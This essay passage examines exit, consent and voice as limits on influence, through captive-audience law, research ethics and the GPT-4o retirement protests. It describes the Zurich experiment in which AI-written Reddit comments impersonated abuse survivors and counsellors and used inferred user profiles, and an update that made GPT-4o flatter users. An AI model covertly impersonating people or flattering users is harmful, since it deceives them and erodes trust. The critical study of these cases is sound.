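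The National Labor Relations Board's ban on captive audience meetings still seems to be in force, though perhaps not for long. Amazon challenged it on free speech grounds in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, but the board had applied the ban only to future meetings, not to the ones Amazon had already held. Campbell (2026), in *11th Circ. Doubts Amazon's Appeal Of Captive Audience Ban*, reported that judges at a hearing in May doubted whether the company had standing to sue. Business groups have instead asked the board to reconsider the ban, as Associated Builders and Contractors does in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2026). The board's Republican majority has grown and has begun to reverse earlier decisions. According to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, the first decision it reversed had protected workers who lose their temper on picket lines.

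About a dozen states have passed similar laws, and these are now in doubt too. California's law, SB 399, forbids employers from punishing workers who skip a meeting about the employer's political or religious opinions. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026), decided on 29 October, the Ninth Circuit left in place an order blocking the law. Because the law applies only to certain subjects, the judges required California to show that it served a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and they held that protecting a captive audience was not enough. Bruenig (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* that courts have accepted that justification only for rules that apply regardless of what a speaker says, or where the government manages its own property, such as buses. The decision also threatens the laws of Alaska, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington,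 which are in the same circuit.

The judges relied partly on an earlier decision against a Florida law that restricted compulsory workplace training promoting certain ideas about race and sex. California's law appealed mostly to the left and Florida's to the right, and each protected employees from messages its supporters disliked. A law that let employees skip every meeting would avoid singling out particular messages, but it would also let them skip necessary ones such as fire drills.

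### Volunteers and prisoners

Researchers have to let participants leave a study. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, says that subjects must be free to end an experiment when continuing seems impossible to them. Current US federal rules go further and normally require researchers to tell participants, as part of informed consent, that they may stop at any time, for any reason, without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to.

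The right to withdraw never excuses a bad study. Before anyone takes part, a review board must check that the researchers have kept risks low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given what the study could achieve. A psychologist who wants to see how long students will listen to a recording that insults them, but has no hypothesis to test, can't win approval by pointing out that the students are free to leave. The Nuremberg Code also requires the scientist to stop if he has reason to expect serious harm, even if the subject is willing to go on. Leaving also comes too late to prevent some injuries, since a dangerous pill can still harm a volunteer who quits an hour after swallowing it.

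Prisoners get extra protection as research subjects. Until 1974, inmates of Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia earned money by letting researchers test skin products and drugs on them. They had agreed, but they had few other ways to earn money. The federal rules now allow only certain kinds of research on prisoners, mainly studies of prison life, problems that particularly affect prisoners, and treatments likely to help those who take part. The risks must be ones that free volunteers would accept. The rewards must not be so attractive, compared with ordinary prison life, that inmates can't weigh the risks properly. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and a prisoner or a prisoners' representative must sit on the review board.

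The Belmont Report (1979), which sets out the principles behind US research ethics, notes that respect for prisoners seems to require letting them volunteer for research, but that prison conditions may subtly coerce them into it. The compromise was to let them take part under stricter rules, which is consistent with the graded claim.

Research ethics comes close to the necessity claim in how it treats the right to withdraw. A researcher usually can't keep an unwilling adult in a study, however harmless or valuable it is. One exception is that US rules allow doctors to test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who can neither agree nor withdraw, if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unsatisfactory and the new one might help them. The doctors must also consult the community beforehand.

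Researchers need participants' continued consent, while Capital Transit did not need its passengers' consent, probably partly because research exposes people to risk for the sake of others. The same distinction helps explain the case of the nurse in the prison day room, who tells inmates about a vaccine for their own benefit. A defender of the necessity claim might therefore do better to limit it to influence that puts people at risk for somebody else's benefit than to limit it to influence exercised for profit.

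### People who have to deal with an AI system

In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that he had told his engineers to sign up for AI coding assistants by the end of the week. He called those who had not to a meeting on Saturday and fired some who had no good excuse.

Those engineers could refuse the assistant only by risking their jobs. This may be acceptable, since employers have always chosen their workers' tools, and an assistant that suggests a line of code is much like a spreadsheet. But an engineer may also ask it whether her pay is fair or whether she should join a union. If her employer has instructed the assistant to discourage unions, her position is much like that of the Amazon workers, except that the system may keep a record of everything she asks. The labour board's ruling concerned meetings,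 and it is unclear whether it would cover a compulsory chatbot, but the reasons behind it apply at least as strongly.

A sensible rule would let the employer require staff to use the assistant for coding, but would bar the employer from using it to campaign and managers from reading what staff ask it about unions. In the United States, a state that made this rule law might face the same objection as California, because the rule singles out a subject. An employer or an AI company could adopt the rule voluntarily.

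Pupils have even less choice, because the law makes them go to school and the school chooses the software. Schools are meant to influence pupils, but there are limits. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state school could not make children salute the flag. By analogy, a school could make a boy practise fractions with an AI tutor, but it shouldn't let the tutor mark him down for his religious opinions. It would also have no good reason to use a tutor that befriended him to keep him coming back in the holidays. Research ethics gives children more say than schools do. A nine-year-old may be able to refuse to join a university's experiment with an AI tutor, but not to refuse the tutor once her school has adopted it.

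Residents may be unable to avoid AI in public services even if they never use it. A woman who needs housing benefit can't apply to a different council because its chatbot is better. She needs something like the right in *Rowan*, a way to refuse the chatbot and reach a human official without losing her place in the queue.

That remedy doesn't work when a system affects a whole street. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) studied how cities use AI to assess and redesign public space. He worked with Montréal residents to build a system that predicts how different groups would rate a street for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity, and applied it to about 45,000 street images. If planners relied on such scores, residents could opt out only by moving away. Mushkani argues that residents should therefore have the right to know about these systems, take part in decisions about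 them, challenge the results and obtain redress.

Since residents can't leave, their staying doesn't show whether they approve, so someone has to ask them, and their answers may be unclear. Mushkani's team adjusted an image generator to match preferences gathered with 30 community organisations, then asked residents to compare its images with the original's. Residents preferred the adjusted version in 700 of 2,100 judgments, the original in 300 and neither in 1,100. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a reason for further discussion, but a city that wants to move quickly might treat them as permission.

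### The claim that fits best

Research ethics plainly rejects the sufficiency claim. Free speech law comes closer to accepting it, since Cohen won partly because people could look away. But fraud and threats are illegal even when the victim could have left, and the Court was deciding what a state may punish, not how people ought to treat each other. The necessity claim fits research fairly well but hardly anything else, since schools influence pupils who have to attend and Washington's commuters had to listen to the radio.

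The graded claim fits best, although the law works more by thresholds than by degrees. A person gets strong protection from unwanted speech at home and much less on a bus, even if she spends three hours a day there. Judges may prefer thresholds because they are easier to apply and leave officials less discretion. A company might respond to a threshold by keeping its users just short of what counts as captive.

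These cases also bear on whether captivity matters in itself or only tends to accompany power. The labour board worried about bosses who could fire people, and the prison rules deal explicitly with parole. Capital Transit's passengers were captive too, but the company had no comparable power over them, and the Court let it play the radio. These examples suggest that power matters more than captivity. *Rowan* is evidence against this, because the Court let a householder block mail from a mail-order company that could not fire her, delay her parole or do much else to her beyond sending mail.

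## The case for consent

Under the consent view, influence is acceptable when the person has knowingly agreed to it. In *Rowan*, a householder could stop a mail-order company from writing to her again, but only after receiving its first advertisement. A stricter rule, based on consent, would have made the company ask first.

People give consent before an influence begins, and to something specific, whereas they exit after it has begun and often have to leave the whole relationship. Suppose a man lets a language app nag him whenever he skips his Spanish. He hasn't agreed to be nagged about buying the premium version. If the sales talk annoys him, he can leave, but then he loses the Spanish too. If the company needed his consent for each kind of nagging, he could refuse the sales talk and keep the lessons.

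Consent can even justify making exit harder, as it did for the drinker who gave a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard. Judging the friend only by how easily the man could get the key back would ignore that the man had asked for it to be difficult.

### Whether staying counts as agreeing

Many online services have terms that treat continued use as acceptance of any change the company makes. Socrates reasoned similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, when he argued that by living in Athens for so long he had made an agreement with its laws. John Locke made the argument famous in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its government and must obey its laws. People who have consented only tacitly can end the obligation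 by giving up the land or leaving, but someone who expressly promises to join a commonwealth is "perpetually and indispensably obliged" to remain its subject.

David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He agreed that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but thought that hardly any government rests on it. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared the claim that this peasant consents by staying to the claim that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep, and would drown if he jumped off, accepts the captain's authority by remaining on board.

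Hume also argued that tacit consent is possible only where a man "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice", an objection that would apply even to people who could easily leave. He thought most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so they don't see staying as a decision. In his view, the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

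A new user of an AI assistant is rather like that foreigner. She picked one product out of several and could have read about it first, so her provider has a better claim to her tacit consent than most kings had to their subjects'. The Coinbase engineers who had to sign up by the end of the week were closer to the man on the ship. A user can also start out like the foreigner and end up like the man on the ship. After six years, her notes, drafts and many of her working habits may depend on the assistant, and she may no longer think of using it as a choice.

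In 1976, the philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. In his example, which T. R. Edward retells, the chairman of a board announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed. Their silence counts as consent only if they know that the chairman is asking for it, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting must also be fairly easy, and its consequences can't be terrible. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* mentions his example of a board whose members can object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow.

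An AI company could meet these conditions. Suppose it plans to let its assistant recommend sponsors' products. It writes to every user a month ahead, explains the change in two sentences and includes a button that turns the recommendations off without affecting anything else. A user who reads the message and does nothing has plausibly agreed. If the message instead tells her that she accepts the change by continuing to use the assistant, she can object only by giving it up. Whether that is too much to ask depends on what she would lose, so this kind of tacit consent raises all the same difficulties as effective exit.

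*Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes a park where a notice tells visitors that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A woman who walks in to enjoy the trees doesn't usually mean to take on an obligation to keep them. On Raz's own definition, a person consents when she acts, or holds back from acting, in the belief that this will change what someone else may or must do, and that observers will understand it that way. By that standard, someone who opens an app to find a soup recipe consents, at most, to being given one.

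In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) tries to defend tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent instead of as residence. Applied to AI products, this definition implies that the #Keep4o protesters who stayed with ChatGPT had not consented to the new model, which seems right. But users who didn't notice the change would count as consenting unless the definition also required them to know about it.

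### Four conditions, tested on terms of service

Medical and research ethics usually set four conditions for valid consent. The person asking for consent must share what matters to the decision (disclosure). The person giving it must grasp that information (understanding), decide without coercion or manipulation (voluntariness), and be capable of making this sort of decision (competence).

A woman who downloads a companion app might tap "I agree" under nine thousand words of terms that let the company personalise content to improve engagement. This hardly discloses that the app will message her after two days' absence because lonely users tend to answer. She hasn't read the terms, so she doesn't understand what she has agreed to. A court might still enforce them, because contract law often requires only that she had a fair chance to read them before she agreed. That standard is reasonable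 for deciding who pays for a cancelled subscription, but meeting it doesn't show that she knowingly accepted this way of bringing her back.

It is less clear whether a user's consent is voluntary. People can voluntarily accept terms they can't negotiate, as they do when they buy a cinema ticket. It matters more whether the user could comfortably do without the product or find another with better terms. The philosopher Seth Lazar has challenged the claim that people use the big platforms voluntarily. Tapping a button to agree also doesn't show that a user is competent to consent, since a nine-year-old can do it as easily as her mother can. An adult's competence can vary too, and a man who was sober when he agreed to late-night messages may be drunk when he receives them.

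An assistant whose behaviour changes after sign-up raises a further problem. Suppose a novelist chooses one in January because it is blunt about her chapters. In June the company updates the model, and the assistant starts praising everything she writes. The terms allowed for updates, so the company has broken no promise. But she agreed to blunt feedback, and if her agreement also covers flattery, it covers almost any change the company makes.

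A workable rule might require fresh consent only when a change affects how the assistant influences people and might reasonably have led them to decide differently. A faster search function would not qualify. The company may not know that such a change has happened, because a model can become more flattering as a side effect of training for something else. But it can at least test for these changes before release and tell users when it finds one later.

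### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tried to change the minds of people on Reddit. They chose r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members, where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive. The forum forbids undisclosed AI-generated comments.

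According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software selected suitable new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also saw a profile of its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posing as an ordinary member posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

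According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers launched 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, and the other 13 carried on. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments in all. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label a public archive of 1,532 comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma.

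One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. A third, posing as a Black man, attacked the Black Lives Matter movement. NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage* reports that one account argued at length against the view that AI should never interact with people on social media.

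The draft gives these success rates:

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the author | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members replying directly | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as the human ones. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made little or no detectable difference to how persuasive the comments were.

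These figures need some caution. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded those that were later deleted. If posters who remained unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, the AI rates are too high. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls or how the forum's reward system works. Giving a delta also takes no effort and may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

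According to the draft, no forum member ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), a post whose heading called the experiment unauthorized. They wrote that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. They had already filed a complaint asking the university to apologise, review its approval process and advise against publication.

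At first, the university promised stricter review and said it had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it called the risks minimal and thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They also apologised and gave up the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

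A university spokesperson said the ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". The committee had told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers had told the profiling model not to worry about ethics or privacy because the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none of the users had.

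### Why leaving was no protection

Everyone on r/changemyview could have closed the page at any moment, but they lacked effective exit because they didn't know there was an experiment to leave. A defender of exit can therefore condemn the study too, but consent better explains what was wrong with it. A member who recognised the first AI comment as AI-written and left within the hour would have had effective exit, yet the researchers would already have read her history, guessed her ethnicity and experimented on her.

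Members had agreed to some kind of persuasion, since they came to the forum to have people change their minds. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report asked why it should matter who wrote the words, given that everyone there uses a pseudonym. It may not matter for some comments, such as an argument that unequal pay would make teachers resent each other, which is as good or bad whoever wrote it. But a description of being abused at fifteen is testimony, and it counts as evidence only if the abuse happened to somebody. Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to first-hand experience in 64.7% of the comments. Members could also tell from the forum's rule against undisclosed AI what sort of persuasion they were agreeing to.

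The researchers said in their defence that asking first would have ruined the study, because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and real propagandists don't ask permission. Research ethics sometimes allows for this. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may go ahead without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Afterwards, researchers must explain themselves to the participants and let them withdraw their data. To do research in a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would in a school.

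Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it. The researchers also never got permission from the moderators. Letting people withdraw their data afterwards is a weak remedy because it doesn't undo the conversation.

Also, another method would probably have worked. Other researchers study AI persuasion with people who have agreed to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes large experiments in which every participant gave informed consent. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants first read a warning that what they were told might be inaccurate, and those the AI had tried to mislead got a corrective explanation before leaving. The Zurich team could reply that these people knew they were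 talking to an AI.

For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, researchers told some participants that they were chatting with a human when they were not, but recruited only people who had agreed to take part in deceptive studies. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* drew on a similar pool. On its recruitment site, 87% of participants had accepted possible deception, often months earlier, so the researchers thought it was unlikely to be on their minds. Forgetting the warning helps the research because people behave naturally, but consent they have forgotten doesn't help them protect themselves. Still, they once had a real chance to refuse, which no one on r/changemyview had.

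In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research calls the Zurich study unethical but thinks companies are probably running many similar experiments with less oversight. It offers no evidence for this, though companies routinely compare versions of a product on their users, and their terms usually permit it.

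### Objections to consent, and some replies

A sceptic might object that most influence needs no consent. A newspaper columnist doesn't ask her readers' permission before trying to change their votes, and a friend doesn't ask a man's permission before telling him he drinks too much. This seems right, and it means that people need to give permission only for what others may not otherwise do to them, such as profile them secretly or wear down their resolve. So the consent view depends on a prior account of which influences people are entitled to refuse.

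The fact that nobody reads the terms counts more against terms of service than against consent. Surgeons get consent by explaining the operation, and good ones check that the patient has understood. A companion app could likewise ask one plain question when the matter first comes up: "May I message you if you haven't been here for two days?" Philosophers and lawyers call this specific consent.

Unpredictability is a more serious problem. The company can't list everything its assistant might write next year, so the user can't agree to each item. But a surgeon may also find something unexpected during an operation, so patients agree to a purpose and some limits. Similarly, a user could let an assistant use what it knows about her to help with goals she has set, but forbid it to use that knowledge to keep her talking. The company would then have to keep the assistant within those limits, which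 may be technically difficult.

Permission can also expire unless the user renews it, which helps when users have forgotten they signed up or the product has changed. But repeated requests tire users. If an assistant needs permission for eight kinds of influence and each permission lasts three months, its user gets 32 requests a year. With five such products she gets 160, and long before the last one she will be tapping "yes" just to dismiss them. Companies that want users to agree without thinking have some reason to ask too often.

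The best reply is to ask rarely and treat silence as refusal. Simmons's board could take silence for agreement because everyone was in the room and listening, but an app's users mostly aren't. If a user ignores a request, the messages should stop. Someone still has to decide, before any user has agreed to anything, which influences need a request and what happens without one.

Conversational AI systems pose a further problem because they may request permission themselves, and may have learned that people agree more readily just after the system has comforted them. Putting the request on a plain settings page, outside the conversation, with equally prominent yes and no buttons would reduce this risk.

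Individual consent doesn't protect everyone affected, either. Even if every post's author on r/changemyview had agreed to the experiment, thousands of others would still have read the comments without being asked for consent. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can function if they don't. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest researchers should consult communities as well as individuals.

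Finally, specific consent means little unless users can refuse one thing and keep the rest. A company may object that sponsored recommendations fund the product, so users who refuse them depend on the revenue from those who accept. It could sell a version without the recommendations, but then refusing costs money, and the users who agree will tend to be those who can't afford to refuse.

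## The case for giving users a say

Consent lets a user accept or refuse what a company proposes, and voice also lets her try to change it. If her assistant's maker plans to add sponsored recommendations, she might demand that they be clearly labeled, or left out of answers about medicines, and keep using the assistant while she argues.

### Why the best critics leave first

*Exit, Voice and Reform* recounts that Hirschman got the idea for his book on a dreadful train journey in Nigeria. He concluded that competition from lorries was making the trains worse, not better as an economist would expect, because the customers most likely to complain had moved to the roads. The railway could also fall back on public money, so losing their fares did it little harm.

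The same thing could happen to an AI assistant. Suppose one has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 50 check its sources and write in when one is wrong. The company switches to a cheaper model that invents more citations. Those 50 notice first and mind most, and 40 of them move to a rival. This reduces the company's revenue by only 4%, but it removes 80% of the people who reported errors. The remaining subscribers still get the invented citations, and the next cut in quality will draw even fewer complaints.

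Hirschman noted that a price rise drives away the customers who cared least about the product, since they were barely willing to pay the old price. A fall in quality can instead drive away those who cared most, because they will often pay more for something better.

Hirschman did not conclude that people should have to stay, since the threat of leaving gives a complaint force. But once a customer has left, the company has no reason to answer her. He worried most about a moderate amount of exit, which can rid a lazy monopoly of its critics without endangering its income. He described one result as "an exploitation of the poor by the lazy", since those who can't afford the alternative are usually poor.

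People who can't easily leave may complain more. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) predicted that complaints would be more common in markets with few competitors, and tested this on tweets to major American airlines. Passengers tweeted more when service got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Someone whose city has one main airline will probably have to fly with it again, so she has reason to want it to improve. The number of tweets doesn't show whether the airline did improve.

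### Whether AI companies govern their users

For Hirschman, voice was mainly a way to get better trains and schools. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a reason to want voice even when the product is good. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he argues that the companies behind search engines, social networks and AI assistants govern their users. He defines governing as deciding on the norms of a community or institution, putting them into practice and enforcing them.

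Lazar thinks that when a company trains its assistant to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, the real target of control is the user, who loses an option, although people usually say that the company is controlling the assistant. Someone who thinks a law is unjust can break it in public and invite others to join in, but a user whose assistant refuses a request has no way to disobey unless she knows how to trick the assistant. She may also never learn what the rule was.

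Lazar judges power of this kind by what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Suppose an assistant won't discuss the dose of any prescription drug. The rule may be sensible, but users could still ask whether the company has published it, applies it consistently and listens to appeals, and what gave the company the right to decide. Lazar holds that a benevolent ruler who follows fair procedures is still an authoritarian if the people he governs never authorised him. He gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it has its position only because Facebook chose to create it.

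MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, reports two replies that Lazar gave at a seminar to the argument that nobody has to use a company's product. One is that algorithms have become so essential to daily life that most people can't reasonably abstain. The other is that each person's participation affects everyone else. A woman who never opens Twitter still has to live with whatever polarisation it causes.

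The first reply is more convincing about algorithms in general than about any one assistant, since someone who dislikes ChatGPT can try Claude or Gemini, or write without an assistant. Lazar answers that a choice between two awful regimes gives neither authority, so being able to switch counts only if the alternative is well governed. Even then, he thinks it unfair for a careless company to excuse itself by pointing to a careful rival, which bears the whole burden of treating people properly. He adds that "take it or leave it" is not how equals settle the terms on which they live together. If he is right, even being able to switch in a minute is not enough to make an assistant's influence on a user acceptable.

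The second reply holds however easy it is to leave, but it also raises a problem for people who want to give users a say. If an assistant makes its users more extreme, their neighbours suffer too, and a vote among users would exclude those neighbours.

Lazar's argument also fits some kinds of AI influence better than others. He distinguishes governing from other influence, such as targeted advertising, where he thinks the demand for fair procedures and proper authority is weaker. An assistant that refuses a request is applying a rule, but one that steers a runner towards a brand of shoe is closer to an advertisement, and the runner may need protection from deception more than she needs a vote. Lazar also thinks the standards should depend on how much is at stake, how much of people's lives the power covers and how few people control it. By those measures, a companion that someone talks to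 for three hours a day deserves more scrutiny than a shopping assistant.

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that Lazar should have started by asking what options the people who live under the power need to avoid oppression. She points out that the law can also remove options without forbidding anything. If the state won't marry a couple, they cannot defy it by being married anyway. OpenAI likewise took GPT-4o off a menu without ever prohibiting anyone from talking to it.

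Jørgensen takes an idea from writing about cities, that residents have a right to shape a place as well as use it, and concludes that people should have "appropriate influence" over the rules that govern them online. How much influence is appropriate remains open. Users could reasonably claim a say in when an assistant may bring up their medical history, but probably not in the colour of its buttons.

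### The protest over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o as an option for the #Keep4o protesters, but the dispute continued because users who chose it could still get replies from another model. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it could pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed later that month that this could happen in the middle of a chat. A user might select GPT-4o, mention that her father had died, and get her next answer from GPT-5.

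On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Four days later it also ended outside developers' access to the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. Protesters had asked for a permanent copy of that version, but according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the newest fixed copy OpenAI has released dates from November 2024. Posting declined after February but continued until at least the end of March, when the study's data end.

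Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. Two researchers read and coded them all, and Lai then used lists of words and phrases to test what turned grief into protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or having a voice, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. The share was 51.6% in the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Talk of friendship and betrayal did not increase in the same way.

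Lai takes this to suggest people began to demand rights when they felt someone else had imposed the decision on them. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The explanation is plausible, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and a person who writes "forced" is already close to complaining about rights.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them by topic, reason and demand. About 27,600 posts demanded something specific, and many made more than one demand:

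| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restoring or keeping access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to rerouting and other changes in how the model behaved | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| A fairer transition, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, for example by releasing the model | 4% |
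| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

Slightly more posts asked OpenAI to account for itself than asked for the model back. This supports the view that users wanted a say in the decision as well as a particular product. The percentages are rough because the study has not yet reported checks on how the posts' demands were sorted. So far it has reported checks only on how their reasons were sorted, using a sample of 200 and one human coder.

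### Why protesters did not simply switch

Only 2.3% of the posts that GPT-4o mini could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another model. Lai also found few stories of people moving, and attributes this partly to how users thought of their companions. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. For this user, Rui existed only in that model, and another company's assistant would have been someone else even if it had read all of Rui's old messages. Like the Soulmate users who mourned their companions as dead, people who think this way can't rebuild their companion elsewhere. Many people also relied on ChatGPT for work or study. Users protested because leaving meant giving up what they were trying to keep.

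However, the 2.3% does not show how many people left. Someone who had moved happily to Claude would have had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o. Both studies sampled people who were speaking out, which makes exit look rare.

The first protest probably kept GPT-4o available for another six months. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to adapt and preferred the old model's conversational style. The protest may also have led OpenAI to give about two weeks' notice in 2026, after it removed the model abruptly in 2025. But the number of posts peaked around the final retirement, and this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

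Hirschman's account may explain why the larger protest achieved less. In August 2025 OpenAI could only guess how many customers would cancel. By February it had six months of records showing who still chose GPT-4o, and could estimate what losing them would cost. Neither study tests this explanation, and there are others. For example, OpenAI may have become more certain that the model was bad for some people.

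### Whose complaints count

OpenAI had some grounds for thinking so. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the answers were too flattering, and it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. If OpenAI was right, some protesters were campaigning for a product that harmed them or others. Many protesters rejected this description. About 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded, or to similar attempts to discredit them, and one user in Lai's sample wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression".

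Both sides could be right about different people. Counting posts cannot show which experience was more common, because a man whom the model had flattered into a ruinous business plan would be unlikely to post #Keep4o, and his wife would be even less likely to do so.

The 6,270 protesting accounts, which posted about ten times each on average, were also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Most users said nothing, perhaps because they preferred GPT-5, hadn't noticed the change or didn't expect anyone to listen. Their silence is no better evidence of approval than the fact that Hume's peasant stays in his country.

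Martin argues in *Spillovers from Voice and Exit* that more voice for one person tends to mean less for another, because listeners have limited time. He compares influence in a debate to success in music, where small advantages bring enormous rewards. Artists who have sold at least 10 million records in the United States average 25 million, while the Beatles have sold 178 million. Similarly, a complaint that gets noticed early attracts replies, which draw more attention to it. If OpenAI's staff spent a week reading about GPT-4o, they had less time for, say, a blind user whose screen reader had stopped working with the app.

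Taylor replies to defenders of voice that exit often does more for the weak. A shy man who writes poor English can cancel a subscription as effectively as a newspaper columnist, but the columnist's complaint will probably get an answer first. Martin adds that the pressure to keep customers can also help people who can't leave.

Hirschman thought that the people who left the Nigerian railways made things worse for those who stayed. Whether this is true of a given company depends largely on whether it minds losing customers. The railway could fall back on the treasury. An AI company that loses money on every free user may be glad to lose some of them, while one that depends on subscriptions has more reason to worry. And being able to cancel, however easily, did not help the user who was attached to Rui.

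Even if every user voted, some would lose. If 70% of users wanted an assistant to soften its criticism, a novelist who relied on its bluntness would lose out, whereas a market might supply both kinds of assistant. MacInnes similarly worries that ordinary people, as well as companies, can use digital platforms to force others to conform. This suggests that companies should let individuals choose where possible, such as by offering a setting for how blunt the assistant is. Users have a stronger claim to a collective say when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as whether to keep running an old model.

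### How the public reaches a model now

Most users can already shape a model by rating its answers. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI has used the ratings in training. The company said the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery in the April 2025 update, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Those ratings may have changed the model more than any petition did. But users were judging one answer at a time, and probably few meant to ask for a model that flattered them. OpenAI also decides how much the ratings count, and it can ignore them.

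In 2023, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Claude's constitution, the list of principles Anthropic was already using to train it. The researchers trained an experimental model on the public's list. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disabled people, to Claude's constitution, but it was not obliged to add any. The participants were all American, though Claude has users in many other countries.

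Even a binding vote would leave a lot for the model to decide. Lazar observes that Claude's first constitution, which Anthropic has since replaced, was full of overlapping and ambiguous principles, and that the model did most of the interpreting. If the public voted for both honesty and kindness, the model would still have to decide what to tell a teenager who has written a bad poem.

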